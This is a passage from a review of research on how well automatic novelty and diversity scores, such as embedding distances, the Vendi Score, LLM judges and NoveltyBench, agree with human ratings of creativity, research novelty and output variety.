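Moon and colleagues also placed human and AI answers in one collection and compared their positions with ratings from automatic scorers. On the Alternate Uses Task, people's answers in sparse regions received higher ratings, with a slope of 0.45, while the slope for AI answers was −0.11. Nobody rated the AI answers by hand, and their ratings on this task came from the scorer CLAUS, so the negative slope could reflect a problem with the distances, the scorer or both.

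Another way to compare answers is to count how many people had the same idea. Bangash, Veera and colleagues (2025) automate this measure of rarity in *MUSERAG*. They point out that answers with similar embeddings may rephrase one idea or reflect completely different intentions. Their system therefore uses embeddings only to find groups of earlier ideas that might match. A language model then classifies the new answer as part of one of these groups or as the start of a new one. For example, "hold papers down" belongs with "use as a paperweight". An idea earns 3 points if at most 1% of participants had it, 2 points if at most 3% did and 1 point if at most 10% did.

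The participants' overall scores correlated at 0.89 with scores based on human grouping. Agreement about the groups was lower, at 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement between two human annotators was 0.66. One sorted the answers to a typical task into about 400 groups and the other into about 231, so they often disagreed about whether an answer was a new idea or a variation on an old one.

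### Research ideas

Experts judging a research idea compare it with a large literature, which is closer to how a novelty detector works. In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested several scores on 93 language-processing ideas that experts had rated for novelty from 1 to 10. Their simple baselines were nearest-neighbour distances to earlier papers, calculated with three existing encoders.

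| Method | Correlation with average expert rating |
|---|---|
| Distance, SciNCL encoder | 0.16 |
| Distance, E5 encoder | 0.29 |
| Distance, SPECTER2 encoder | 0.33 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 0.37 |
| LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 |
| LLM judge, GPT-5 Mini | 0.37 |
| LLM judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 |

With only 93 ideas, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.33 runs from about 0.14 to 0.50, which is too wide to show whether GPT-5.2 is better than the SPECTER2 distance. SciNCL's correlation is not clearly different from zero.

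Liu and colleagues' own method replaces the single distance with separate distances for the problem an idea addresses, the method it proposes and the findings it expects. This partly answers Goodman's question about the respect in which two things are similar. The researchers trained an encoder for each distance, using pairs of papers linked by citations. A language model breaks an idea into claims, and the relevant encoder finds the closest earlier work for each claim. The novelty score is 1 minus the average similarity between the claims and their closest matches, with more weight on claims that are central to the argument.

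The new encoders separate related papers from unrelated ones much more clearly than the original SPECTER2. With SPECTER2, two papers on related problems had an average similarity of 0.94 and unrelated ones 0.84, an example of the narrow cone. After training, the averages were 0.79 and 0.06. Yet the correlation between distance and expert ratings was only 0.04 higher than with SPECTER2. An encoder that separates related and unrelated papers well can still be poor at ranking ideas by novelty.

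One idea shows how false novelty can arise. The idea was to combine conflicting answers to a question through "probabilistic opinion pooling", an established technique that statisticians often call linear opinion pooling. The encoder for methods did not match it to that earlier work, and the closest match was a 2015 paper on combining belief functions. Most of the idea's other claims had no close match either, so the method gave it 9.79. The experts recognised a known technique in a new setting and gave it an average of 5.67.

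### How well LLM judges do

GPT-5.2 had the highest correlation in that test, but a judge can rank ideas fairly well and still be bad at judging whether a particular idea is new. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from submissions to a machine-learning conference, keeping only papers whose reviewers largely agreed about novelty. Seven language models scored each of the 277 test ideas from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel), using summaries of related work.

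The best model, GPT-5, had a macro F1 of 17.2 out of 100, while random guessing would get about 18. Macro F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives a score) with recall (the share of ideas deserving that score that it finds), then averages the results across the five scores. GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average, while giving every idea a 3 would have been off by only 0.86.

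No model correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas that reviewers had considered not novel. The models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4, even though their written reasons often resembled those of the reviewers. An LLM judge that scores this way would be a poor filter for repeated ideas, because it rates nearly everything as at least somewhat novel.

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges could also be unstable. In about 20% of cases, a judge gave contradictory answers when the question changed from whether a solution was conventional to whether it was unconventional. For research papers, the highest correlation between a judge's ratings of the contribution and the reviewers' was 0.23. These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

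### Distances inside a single piece of work

Some scores need no reference set because they measure how far apart the parts of one answer are. Like semantic distance, they are based on the theory that creative ideas join remote concepts. Lu and colleagues designed one that uses a language model to extract the five most distinct concepts from a text, then averages the pairwise distances between the concepts' embeddings. They tested it on 30 creative and 30 uncreative examples from each of three fields.

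| Field | Creative examples | Score | Uncreative examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film plots | written by people | 0.447 | written by language models | 0.421 |
| Practical problems | unconventional solutions | 0.402 | conventional solutions | 0.402 |
| Research | accepted papers | 0.420 | rejected papers | 0.435 |

None of the differences is clearly larger than chance would produce, and for research papers the difference is in the wrong direction. The labels are also imperfect, since a conference can reject an original paper for other reasons. Lu and colleagues asked people to pick the more creative of two examples, and the choices matched the labels 73% of the time. The experiment has too few examples to rule out a weak relation, but this score would be of little use for choosing single items.

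The Divergent Association Task, a well-known test for people, works in a similar way. Test-takers name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and their score is the mean pairwise distance between the nouns multiplied by 100. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, gave this and three other association tests to 55 language models and compared the results with existing benchmarks of creative work.

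The task did predict creative writing scores on three benchmarks. Its correlation was 0.49 with Chatbot Arena, the only one that measures human judgement directly, by having users vote for the piece they prefer. The correlations with the other two, which use LLM judges, were 0.76 and 0.61. More capable models tend to do better at everything, so Schapiro and colleagues also removed the part of each benchmark score that a test of general knowledge and reasoning could predict. The correlations were then 0.39, 0.53 and 0.68, all statistically significant.

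The other kinds of creative work were harder to predict. After the adjustment for general ability, no test significantly predicted more than one of the four kinds studied, which also included research ideas and new combinations of concepts. None of the four tests significantly predicted how much a model's answers varied across repeats of the same prompt. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the noun task, but 39 of its 40 lists contained the word "quasar". The words within each list were varied, but much the same words appeared from list to list.

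A high score on the test does not require creativity. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that picks words using the distances between their embeddings. It scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and language models 81.1. The correlations with creative writing suggest that the test measures something useful in the models they studied, but training a model to raise its score could easily break that connection.

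### Are the human ratings to blame?

Human ratings are an imperfect standard because experts disagree. In Liu and colleagues' test, two experts scoring the same research idea typically differed by 1.8 points on a ten-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.25. This disagreement limits how closely any distance score can correlate with the ratings, so it could partly explain a low correlation.

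For the Alternate Uses Task, noise in the human ratings can explain only a small part of semantic distance's poor results. Semantic distance has a correlation of 0.20 with human ratings, while a model reaches 0.813. If both figures come from the same ratings, those ratings are consistent enough that removing their noise would raise the correlation of semantic distance to at most 0.20 / 0.813, or about 0.25.

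Noise matters more for the research ideas. Liu and colleagues argue that their correlation of 0.37 is close to the practical limit, because individual experts agree with one another no better than that. But they compared their method with the average of several experts, which is more reliable than a single opinion. If a is the agreement between single experts and k experts rate each idea, the noise ceiling for the correlation is

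√( k × a / (1 + (k − 1) × a) )

With a = 0.25 and three experts per idea, this is about 0.71. Correcting for noise would raise the SPECTER2 distance's correlation from 0.33 to about 0.47, which is moderate but still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Ratings can also reflect things other than novelty, and averaging more raters doesn't remove a bias they share. The usual instructions for the Alternate Uses Task tell raters to consider cleverness, which a distance can't measure. A scorer trained on the ratings can learn to reproduce the raters' judgments of cleverness, along with any other consistent habits they have. Part of OCSAI's advantage may therefore come from predicting qualities other than novelty.

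This problem is easier to detect when raters judge originality and quality separately. In the pizzeria task, the score Moon and colleagues used was related to originality but hardly to quality, so a single rating that mixed the two would probably have hidden some of the relation. For the brick and the knife, however, the score had almost no relation to ratings that were meant to measure originality.

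Clear instructions and a shared reference set might also reduce disagreement. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge 51 research ideas as novel, moderately novel or not novel, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.64. Some disagreements arose because the experts relied on papers they happened to know. In a second round, the experts could use only the papers provided and chose between novel and not novel. An idea counted as novel if it differed from every paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combined these in a new way, or applied them to a new field. Kappa rose to 0.68, and in four of the eight remaining disagreements one expert had overlooked a detail in a paper.

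Shahid and colleagues' automatic checker uses the same definition. It narrows the literature to 100 papers by embedding distance, and a language model picks the ten most relevant. The model then compares the idea with those ten, guided by examples that the experts had labelled. Distance affects which papers the model compares with the idea but does not decide whether the idea is new. If the distance search ranks a relevant paper too low, the comparison leaves it out, and an old idea can look novel.

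## Diversity scores against human judgements of variety

A diversity score describes a whole set, so testing one means asking people to judge the variety of whole sets. Albuquerque and colleagues collected 24,591 such judgements from 20 people to compare five image generators. They checked how often the Vendi Score, which measures the effective number of distinct items in a set, matched those judgements.

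### People need to know which variety to judge

The researchers first tested the question itself, using sets whose variety they controlled. For flowers and colour, one set showed roses in eight colours, another showed eight kinds of red flower, and a third showed eight kinds of flower, each in a different colour. Someone judging colour should find the first and third sets more diverse than the second. The researchers made similar sets for nine other pairs of subject and attribute, such as chairs and material. Raters saw two sets side by side and could pick the left, the right, "equally diverse" or "unable to answer".

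When the question didn't name an attribute, raters gave the intended answer 30% of the time for sets of four images and 27% for sets of eight, which is about chance level. Raters could reasonably have judged variety by a different attribute from the one the researchers intended, for example by finding eight kinds of red flower more varied than eight roses. Naming the attribute raised accuracy to 83% for sets of four, but only to 53% for sets of eight. Having raters first count the different colours or materials in each set raised accuracy on the larger sets to 78%.

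Some of the remaining errors came from the images. The answer key was based on the prompts used to generate them. One set was supposed to show chairs in eight materials, but every rater counted only three or four kinds because some of the chairs, such as those meant to be metal and aluminium, looked much the same.

The main study used the counting question for 86 pairs of subject and attribute, such as trees and their species. Each generator made 20 images per prompt, which the researchers combined into ten sets of eight, and five people judged each comparison. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among raters, was above 0.8 for every pair of generators, whereas it had reached only about 0.25 for experts rating research ideas. People can therefore agree well about variety if the question is specific enough, so disagreement among raters is a poor explanation for any mismatch between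 a score and their judgements here.

### How often the Vendi Score picks the same set

For each comparison, Albuquerque and colleagues checked whether raters found the set with the higher Vendi Score more diverse. They left out sets that raters called equally diverse, so guessing would be right half the time. The score agreed with raters on about 65% of comparisons. Agreement rose to about 80% for the quarter of comparisons in which the raters' counts differed by more than four.

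The Vendi Score was poor at recognising ties, which are pairs of sets that raters called equally diverse. The researchers measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a tied pair has a smaller gap in scores than a pair that isn't tied. It was below 0.6 for every encoder, and guessing would give 0.5. A developer who sees two nearly equal Vendi Scores therefore can't assume that people would find the sets equally varied.

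The choice of encoder made little difference across all the comparisons. On the easier quarter, encoders that use only the image did best, including Inception, an older network trained to label ImageNet photographs. But Inception did badly on the controlled sets. Albuquerque and colleagues attribute this contrast to the way generators usually fail. A generator with little variety tends to make almost the same picture again and again, and Inception's embeddings are good at detecting this. They are much less useful when something other than the attribute in question changes, such as the background behind the same animal.

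Suppose, for example, that an encoder adds 0.7 to the similarity of two pictures if they show the same animal and 0.3 if they have the same background. Each set below contains eight pictures.

| Set | Similarity of every pair | Vendi Score | Kinds of animal | Kinds of background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One capybara on one beach, repeated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One capybara in eight places | 0.7 | about 3.0 | 1 | 8 |
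| Eight animals on one beach | 0.3 | about 6.4 | 8 | 1 |

The repeated picture scores 1 however the encoder weights animals and backgrounds, so almost any encoder can detect the repetition. The scores for the capybara and beach pictures depend entirely on those weights. The capybara pictures score 3.0, although someone interested in animals would see no variety in them. Their Vendi Score is also lower than that of the beach pictures, which someone interested in backgrounds would consider less varied.

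Real encoders seem to give the main object most of the weight. *GeoDiv* (2026) compared the Vendi Score with separate measures of variety, calculated from a model's answers to questions about the images and not from human ratings. The correlation was moderate for the appearance of the main object, but weak or very weak for backgrounds, signs of wealth and the state of repair. A high Vendi Score could easily mislead a developer who wants pictures of houses from both richer and poorer neighbourhoods.

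### Telling the encoder what to look for

Naming the attribute helped people, so it might also help an encoder. Albuquerque and colleagues tried this with models that combine an image and a text into one embedding, pairing each image with one of four questions. For apples and colour, the questions would be "What is the color of the apple?", "What is the color?", "What is the apple?" and, as a control, "Where is the Eiffel Tower?"

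The relevant questions did not consistently do better than the one about the Eiffel Tower. The researchers conclude that the embeddings mostly represent the image and that the text has little effect on them. Conditioning on text can help only if the encoder uses the text to change which differences count, as the changing weights do in Nosofsky's model.

*T-DIG* (2026) addresses the choice of similarity measure by calculating the Vendi Score from TPIPS, which was trained using human similarity judgements and compares images on a named visual aspect, such as lighting or pose. People's judgements of pairs may still not predict how varied they find a whole set, so a developer would need to test the score against human ratings of sets.

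Albuquerque and colleagues also scored diversity by having PaLI, a multimodal model, give a one-word answer for each image and counting the different words. On the controlled sets, this score came second only to the Vendi Score with a ViT image classifier. They also asked Gemini models to count the different values of the attribute in two sets and then choose the more diverse set. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the answer key more often than the human raters did. It differed from them mainly on architectural styles, where the researchers suspect that cultural background affects how well people can judge. The Gemini test used only the ten controlled subjects, so it doesn't show how well Gemini would match people on the generators' ordinary output.

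### Different words or different meaning

Text has a problem similar to the one with animals and backgrounds. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) distinguish diversity of content (what a text says) from diversity of form (how it says it). In one of their examples, the question is "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The answers "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really" differ in content, while "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" differ mostly in form.

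To separate variety of content from variety of wording, Tevet and Berant asked crowdworkers to write five responses to a prompt whose content differed as much as possible. The same workers then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times. Both sets varied widely in wording, but only the first varied in content. Ten other people rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. The researchers collected 200 sets for each of three tasks and looked for the cut-off score that best separated sets with high content diversity from sets with low content diversity. Random guessing would classify half the sets correctly.

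| Task | Share of distinct word sequences | Embedding distance | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a story | 77% | 90% | 95% |
| Replying to a comment | 67% | 79% | 81% |
| Completing a three-word prompt | 68% | 81% | 89% |

The embedding measure was the mean pairwise cosine distance between embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a sentence encoder. It clearly beat the measure based on word sequences, and for replies it was almost as accurate as people. This is one of the better results for embedding distances, partly because Sentence-BERT was trained on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity in meaning, which is much the same judgement as the one tested here.

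In a second test, Tevet and Berant varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each word. For replies, temperature correlated at 0.89 with the score based on distinct word sequences, 0.80 with the Sentence-BERT distance and 0.81 with human ratings. They infer that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. Raising it may therefore increase a word-based diversity score while adding little new content.

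This second test also suggests that averaging over pairs may miss something about the set, even when people judge the pairs. For replies, the researchers had people rate the similarity of all ten pairs in a set of five, then averaged the ratings in the same way as mean pairwise distance. These averages correlated with temperature at 0.74, compared with 0.81 when people rated the set as a whole, and cost three times as much to collect. But temperature is a weak standard for diversity, so the difference may not hold for diversity of content.

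### A new test on the same data

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) uses Tevet and Berant's larger collection of about 6,000 sets to test a diversity score that needs no embeddings. A language model reads the responses in sequence, and the score measures how hard the last one is to predict from the others. If the responses repeat one idea, the last one should be fairly predictable. Random text is also hard to predict, so the researchers multiply the result by a measure of how plausible each response is on its own.

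Embedding distance still did better than the new score. With the best cut-off, the new score classified 85% of the sets correctly for three-word prompts, 72% for replies and 72% for stories. Sentence-BERT got 90%, 83% and 87%. Sentence-BERT also did better on the other two versions of the data, even though Khoriaty and colleagues had chosen their formula after seeing how it performed on this benchmark.

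Tevet and Berant also chose a subset of about 3,000 sets in which the share of distinct word sequences had no correlation with content diversity, which makes it a stricter test of whether a measure detects differences in content. Khoriaty and colleagues found that the word-based measure was right about 51% of the time on this subset, close to chance, while Sentence-BERT was right 76% to 85% of the time. Embeddings therefore contain information about content that word counts don't capture.

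Khoriaty and colleagues point out that each low-diversity set in the data paraphrases one response, often a dramatic one, which makes its text unusually surprising to a language model. This weakness affects their own score more directly than an embedding distance. A more serious limit for embeddings is that the low-diversity sets are all deliberate paraphrases, and recognising that five sentences mean the same thing is easier than judging whether five stories with different characters share a plot.

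The choice of encoder also determines whether a diversity score measures content or form. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an encoder for meaning, the mean pairwise distances were almost identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With an encoder for style, they were 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. No one rated these essays for diversity, but both results could be right, because people may have written about much the same things in a wider range of styles.

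### Variety and quality are hard to separate

Human ratings of diversity can also reflect quality. In Tevet and Berant's pilot studies, people gave low diversity ratings to sets of responses that were varied but badly written. The researchers then asked raters to judge the quality of one response first and to ignore quality when judging diversity. They also found that people struggled with sets of more than ten responses. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) cites the fact that people confuse variety with quality as one reason for using a language model's ratings instead.

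*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) may have had the same problem. Three people rated sets of five stories from models trained with three different methods. They rated one method's sets 31% more diverse than another's, while the automatic score rated them only 10.5% more diverse. The paper suggests that raters marked down varied sets if the stories were poor. The paper's own diversity score matched the raters' ranking of the three methods better than cosine distance did, but with only three methods to rank, this is limited evidence against cosine distance.

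Whether this influence of quality is a mistake depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing a story generator has little use for five different bad stories. But a developer who measures quality separately would count it twice by adding a diversity score that also depends on it.

### Counting answers that are worth seeing

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) sorts a model's answers into groups and counts the groups instead of averaging distances. Two answers go in the same group if they are functionally equivalent, meaning that a user who has seen one would probably not benefit from seeing the other. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent, however much their wording differs.

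The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and used 1,000 of them to train a small language model to classify whether two answers are equivalent. To count the different answers in a sample of ten, the program takes each answer in order and compares it with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. It adds the answer to the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does.

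Some prompts ask for something with many good answers, such as a riddle or the best car to buy in 2023, and the others come from real conversations with ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt from 20 models.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 |
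| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 |

Larger models in a family often gave fewer different answers than smaller ones. Five of GPT-4o's answers to the car question all recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, while eight of the researchers named eight different cars. These eight people gave more varied answers than most of the models on the 100 prompts they answered. They all worked or studied at one institution, so a broader group would probably have differed even more.

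Zhang and colleagues also calculated a utility score, which gives no credit for repeats and weights new answers by their quality. Llama 3.2 1B had the most groups but scored 2.81 out of 10, well below Gemma 2 2B's 4.63. When the researchers kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the human group in variety. Telling a model to be original helped only a little.

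### How far to trust the equivalence test

The main text of *NoveltyBench* reports that the classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of 100 pairs held out from training, though an appendix gives 71%. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a similar classifier on the same labels and reached 78%. GPT-4o and o1-mini, prompted to make the same judgement, agreed with people less often, so training on about 1,000 labelled examples worked better for this task than prompting a larger general-purpose model from that time. Zhang and colleagues also found that their classifier matched the human labels better than standard measures of text overlap and a similarity measure based on the embeddings of individual words.

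An error rate of 21% could distort the counts considerably. If each comparison independently had a 21% chance of being wrong, ten equivalent answers would form about 2.1 groups on average, and ten completely different answers would form only about 5.4. The benchmark's averages run from 1.76 to 6.74, outside this range at both ends, so the errors can't be spread so evenly. They probably occur mostly on borderline pairs, and near-copies are easier to recognise. The ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than any exact count.

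Khoriaty and colleagues raise a different concern, that researchers who test another diversity score against the classifier's groups may only learn that two models agree. The original human labels would be a better standard, but only 100 were kept out of training.

Later work using the same prompts also found that training reduces variety. Khoriaty and colleagues sampled answers from four stages of OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. On 39 of the NoveltyBench prompts, their prediction-based score fell from 0.48 for the original model to 0.37 after training on example answers, 0.31 after training on human preferences and 0.30 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The Sentence-BERT distance also fell during training.

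### Agreement on averages and on single outputs

Most of these studies compare models or methods, and a score can do this well even if it often misjudges individual sets. The Vendi Score agreed with raters on only 65% of image comparisons, but in Albuquerque and colleagues' main analysis its overall ranking never reversed a significant difference that the raters had found between two generators.

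Averaging helps to explain this. Suppose one generator makes the more varied set for every one of 86 prompts, and a score rates that set higher 65% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that the score rates that generator higher on most of the prompts is then more than 99%. But errors in the same direction do not cancel. If an encoder gives backgrounds too much weight, a generator that varies only its backgrounds can score higher on nearly every prompt.

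In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between averages and single outputs using 58,090 responses. The responses came from three language models, with five ways of generating varied answers and four sets of prompts, for 60 conditions in all. For each response, they calculated the cosine distance to the nearest of ten ordinary responses from the same model, and Gemini 3 Flash, as an LLM judge, rated the response's novelty compared with those ten. For each set of ten responses, they compared the mean pairwise distance with the judge's rating of diversity.

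| Comparison of embedding distance with the LLM judge | Correlation for novelty | Correlation for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Averages for the 60 conditions | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| All single responses (novelty) or sets (diversity) | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Only outputs for the same prompt | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Embedding distance closely matched the judge's assessment of which conditions produced novel responses. It matched much less closely on which of ten responses to one prompt, generated in the same way, was the most novel. A researcher could reasonably use the distance to compare two ways of prompting, but it is a much weaker guide for choosing the most original of ten answers to show a user.

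The correlations between the condition averages seem to be lower because the measures respond to somewhat different things. Random noise does not explain them, since each measure gave nearly the same results on both halves when the researchers split the prompts at random. The choice of encoder mattered little for novelty, where three encoders had correlations of 0.90 to 0.92 with the judge across conditions, but for diversity the correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.67.

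Part of the agreement on novelty comes from including ordinary sampling as one of the five methods. Ordinary sampling also produced the responses used for comparison, so its novelty was bound to be low on both measures. Leaving it out reduced the correlation for single responses from 0.79 to 0.70.

All these comparisons use a model rather than a person as the standard. Chen, He and colleagues had five LLM judges rate the same outputs, and agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.65 for novelty but only 0.39 for diversity. Gemini 3 Flash agreed least with the other judges about diversity and gave the highest ratings. The correlations for diversity might therefore have been quite different with another judge, and the researchers caution that agreement among judges can't replace human ratings.

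Chen and colleagues trained a language model to give varied responses and compared it with an ordinary model on 18 prompts. Human raters and an LLM judge each scored how strongly they preferred the trained model's variety, with 0.5 meaning no preference. The averages were almost the same, at 0.66 for people and 0.67 for the judge. Chen and colleagues call the two sets of scores highly correlated, but the correlation across the 18 published pairs is only about 0.41. On one prompt, the judge gave 0.80 and people gave 0.51. Eighteen prompts are too few for a precise estimate, but the judge was clearly better at identifying the more varied model than at predicting on which prompts people would notice the difference.

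## Whether scores move correctly when the content is changed on purpose

Human ratings of novelty and variety are expensive to collect, and raters often disagree or let quality sway them. Researchers can test a score without ratings by changing a collection in a way that should clearly raise or lower the score, then checking whether it moves in that direction. For example, if they add a copy of a paper to the earlier literature, the paper's novelty score should fall, and they can check this without deciding how novel the paper was. Software engineers use the same idea, called metamorphic testing, to check programs whose correct output they don't know.

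Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested measures for synthetic data with simple experiments of this kind, each reproducing a known way for a generator to fail. They concluded that all current measures of fidelity and diversity have flaws.

### Errors in the formula and errors in the embedding

A score can be wrong either because the encoder puts items in the wrong positions (embedding error) or because the formula turns accurate distances into a misleading number (formula error).

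Researchers can isolate errors in the formula by placing points by hand, without an encoder. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) placed 16 points in a unit square. The mean pairwise distance reaches its maximum, 0.91, when four points are piled on each corner. It falls to 0.71 when the points are spread over the whole square, even though they then cover far more of the space.

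They also found a case where the Vendi Score falls when it should rise. Three vectors lie on a circle, with 0.6 radians between the first and second and 1.4 between the second and third. Moving the third another 0.1 radians away from both reduces the score from 1.941 to 1.916. The first and third vectors are already more than a right angle apart, and beyond that point the Vendi Score treats vectors as more alike as the angle between them grows.

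Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for a diversity measure. It should rise when any distance between items grows, fall when a duplicate replaces a distinct item, and change smoothly. None of the 14 existing measures they examined meets all three. They constructed two new measures that do, but both take too long to calculate for large collections.

To isolate embedding errors, researchers can edit one sentence and measure how far its embedding moves. *Sentence Smith* (2025) makes five kinds of edit, including adding a negation, swapping who does what to whom, and replacing a word with a broader one, which turns "Penguins can't fly" into the false "Birds can't fly". If the embedding hardly moves, a novelty score based on distance will be too low.

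These tests must control for how many words change. In a first comparison, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) found that reversing a text's meaning moved its embedding less than rewording it in all 180 cases. But a reversal may need only one extra word, such as "not", while a rewording can replace most of the text. In an experiment that controlled for word overlap, reversals moved the embedding more than rewordings did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

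A test can also hide embedding errors if it uses the encoder being tested to change the content. In *PLDiv*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) replaced up to three-quarters of a set of 400 instructions with near-duplicates of the rest, and their new diversity measure tracked the loss of distinct instructions more closely than the alternatives did. They chose the near-duplicates by embedding similarity, using the same encoder that produced the scores. If that encoder places two instructions close together despite an important difference, the test also counts them as near-duplicates.

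### Adding known work to the earlier literature

Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested complete systems, in which both kinds of error can occur. They took 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research, such as code generation and drug discovery. Each paper's reference set was the earlier literature in its area, drawn from a collection of about 1,200 to 1,900 papers.

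They then changed the reference set according to three axioms. A paper's novelty score should fall as the literature covers more of its content (redundancy), rise as the literature becomes less relevant to it (relevance), and fall as the literature becomes more recent (temporality).

Liu and Zhai tested ten systems, eight of them on all three axioms. The simplest score, minimum distance, is the distance to the nearest earlier paper. Relative neighbourhood density ranks a paper by how thinly populated its surroundings are. NovaScore uses a language model to split papers into claims and check whether earlier claims already imply the new ones. The AI Scientist judge is a language model that searches the literature and then labels a paper as novel or not.

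The table shows the percentage of papers whose scores moved in the right direction. A random score would pass about half the time, and an unchanged score counts as a failure. Liu and Zhai ran the AI Scientist judge on only three of the ten areas to limit the cost.

| Change to the literature | Score should | Minimum distance | Relative neighbourhood density | NovaScore | AI Scientist judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
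| Add an exact copy | fall | 100 | 99 | 73 | 70 |
| Add a paraphrase | fall | 99 | 97 | 49 | 73 |
| Scatter a quarter of the paper's claims | fall | 66 | 53 | 43 | 50 |
| Switch to a distant field | rise | 100 | 99 | 46 | 89 |
| Remove the works the paper cites | rise | 59 | 79 | 38 | 64 |
| Replace the newest earlier papers with later ones | fall | 42 | 36 | 31 | 40 |

The minimum distance detects a copy or paraphrase of a paper because that text becomes the paper's new nearest neighbour. It is worse at detecting a paper's claims when they are scattered across other papers. Liu and Zhai extracted about seven claims from each paper's title and abstract, reworded them, and added each to a different earlier paper. A host paper with one extra claim is still mostly about its own subject, so it often remains further away than the existing nearest neighbour. With a quarter of the claims scattered,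 the minimum distance did not change for 34% of papers.

The average score fell from 0.230 to 0.211 when a quarter of the paper's claims were added to the literature, and only to 0.206 when all of them were added. Adding another paper's claims to the same hosts left the average unchanged, so the small declines reflect the paper's own content.

The minimum distance and relative neighbourhood density use the same encoder here, so differences between their results come from the formulas. For 69% of papers, the minimum distance fell further when all the claims were put into one earlier paper than when they were scattered across several. The same was true of relative neighbourhood density for only 7%, because it responds more to several fairly close matches than to the one close match that the minimum distance depends on.

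Comparing claims separately can help, but the results depend on the system. NovaScore often failed to register even an exact copy. OpenNovelty, in which language-model agents write a report that cites earlier work, correctly identified the scattered claims for 76% to 78% of papers in two areas and raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases. It processes about half a million tokens per paper, so finding copies and paraphrases still takes much less computation with embedding distances.

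### Prior work that reviewers named

Liu and Zhai also looked for naturally occurring cases in reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They found 197 in which a reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming a specific earlier work. They scored each paper with and without that work in the literature. The score should be lower when the work is present.

The minimum distance was lower in only 25% of cases and unchanged in the rest. Many of these failures occurred because the formula uses only the nearest neighbour. The named work typically ranked eighth among the paper's nearest neighbours, so the encoder had placed it fairly close. Averaging over about 20 neighbours would have included the named work in more than half the cases. In the others, it lay further away, and finding it might have required a better encoder or a comparison of full texts.

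Relative neighbourhood density moved in the correct direction in 34% of cases. NovaScore moved in the correct direction in 47 cases and in the wrong direction in another 47, as might happen by chance. A language model checked 50 of the cases and labelled 86% as containing a real novelty dispute and being linked to the right paper, so data errors can explain only a small part of these low rates.

### Later work that absorbs a contribution

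A paper from 2020 should look less novel beside the literature of 2021, which may have adopted its ideas. To test whether scores reflect this, Liu and Zhai compared each paper with the newest quarter of the earlier literature and with an equal number of later papers. No system reliably scored papers lower against the later literature. The average minimum distance rose slightly, from 0.252 to 0.259.

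The minimum distance between the tested paper and earlier papers tended to fall when the earlier papers were more recent. Liu and Zhai suggest that this distance mostly reflects the language of a period. A paper resembles others from its own time, so its distance from both older and later papers grows with the years between them, even when later authors have taken up its ideas.

The later papers may also not have built on the contribution yet, since they typically covered only about eight months. Liu and Zhai therefore looked at the 22% of papers that at least one of the later papers cited. Even among these, the minimum distance passed only 48% of the time and relative neighbourhood density 51%. A citation doesn't prove that the later paper contains the same idea, but these results give no reason to use either score to check whether others have since caught up with a project.

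### Why reviewers' novelty ratings are a poor standard

Peer reviewers' ratings seem a more direct check on novelty scores. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to rate the technical and empirical novelty of each submission. For each kind of novelty, Liu and Zhai selected the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers largely agreed.

These ratings almost matched the accept-or-reject decisions. The conference accepted 88 of the 100 papers with the highest technical novelty ratings and rejected 99 of the 100 with the lowest. For empirical novelty, the figures were 95 and 99.

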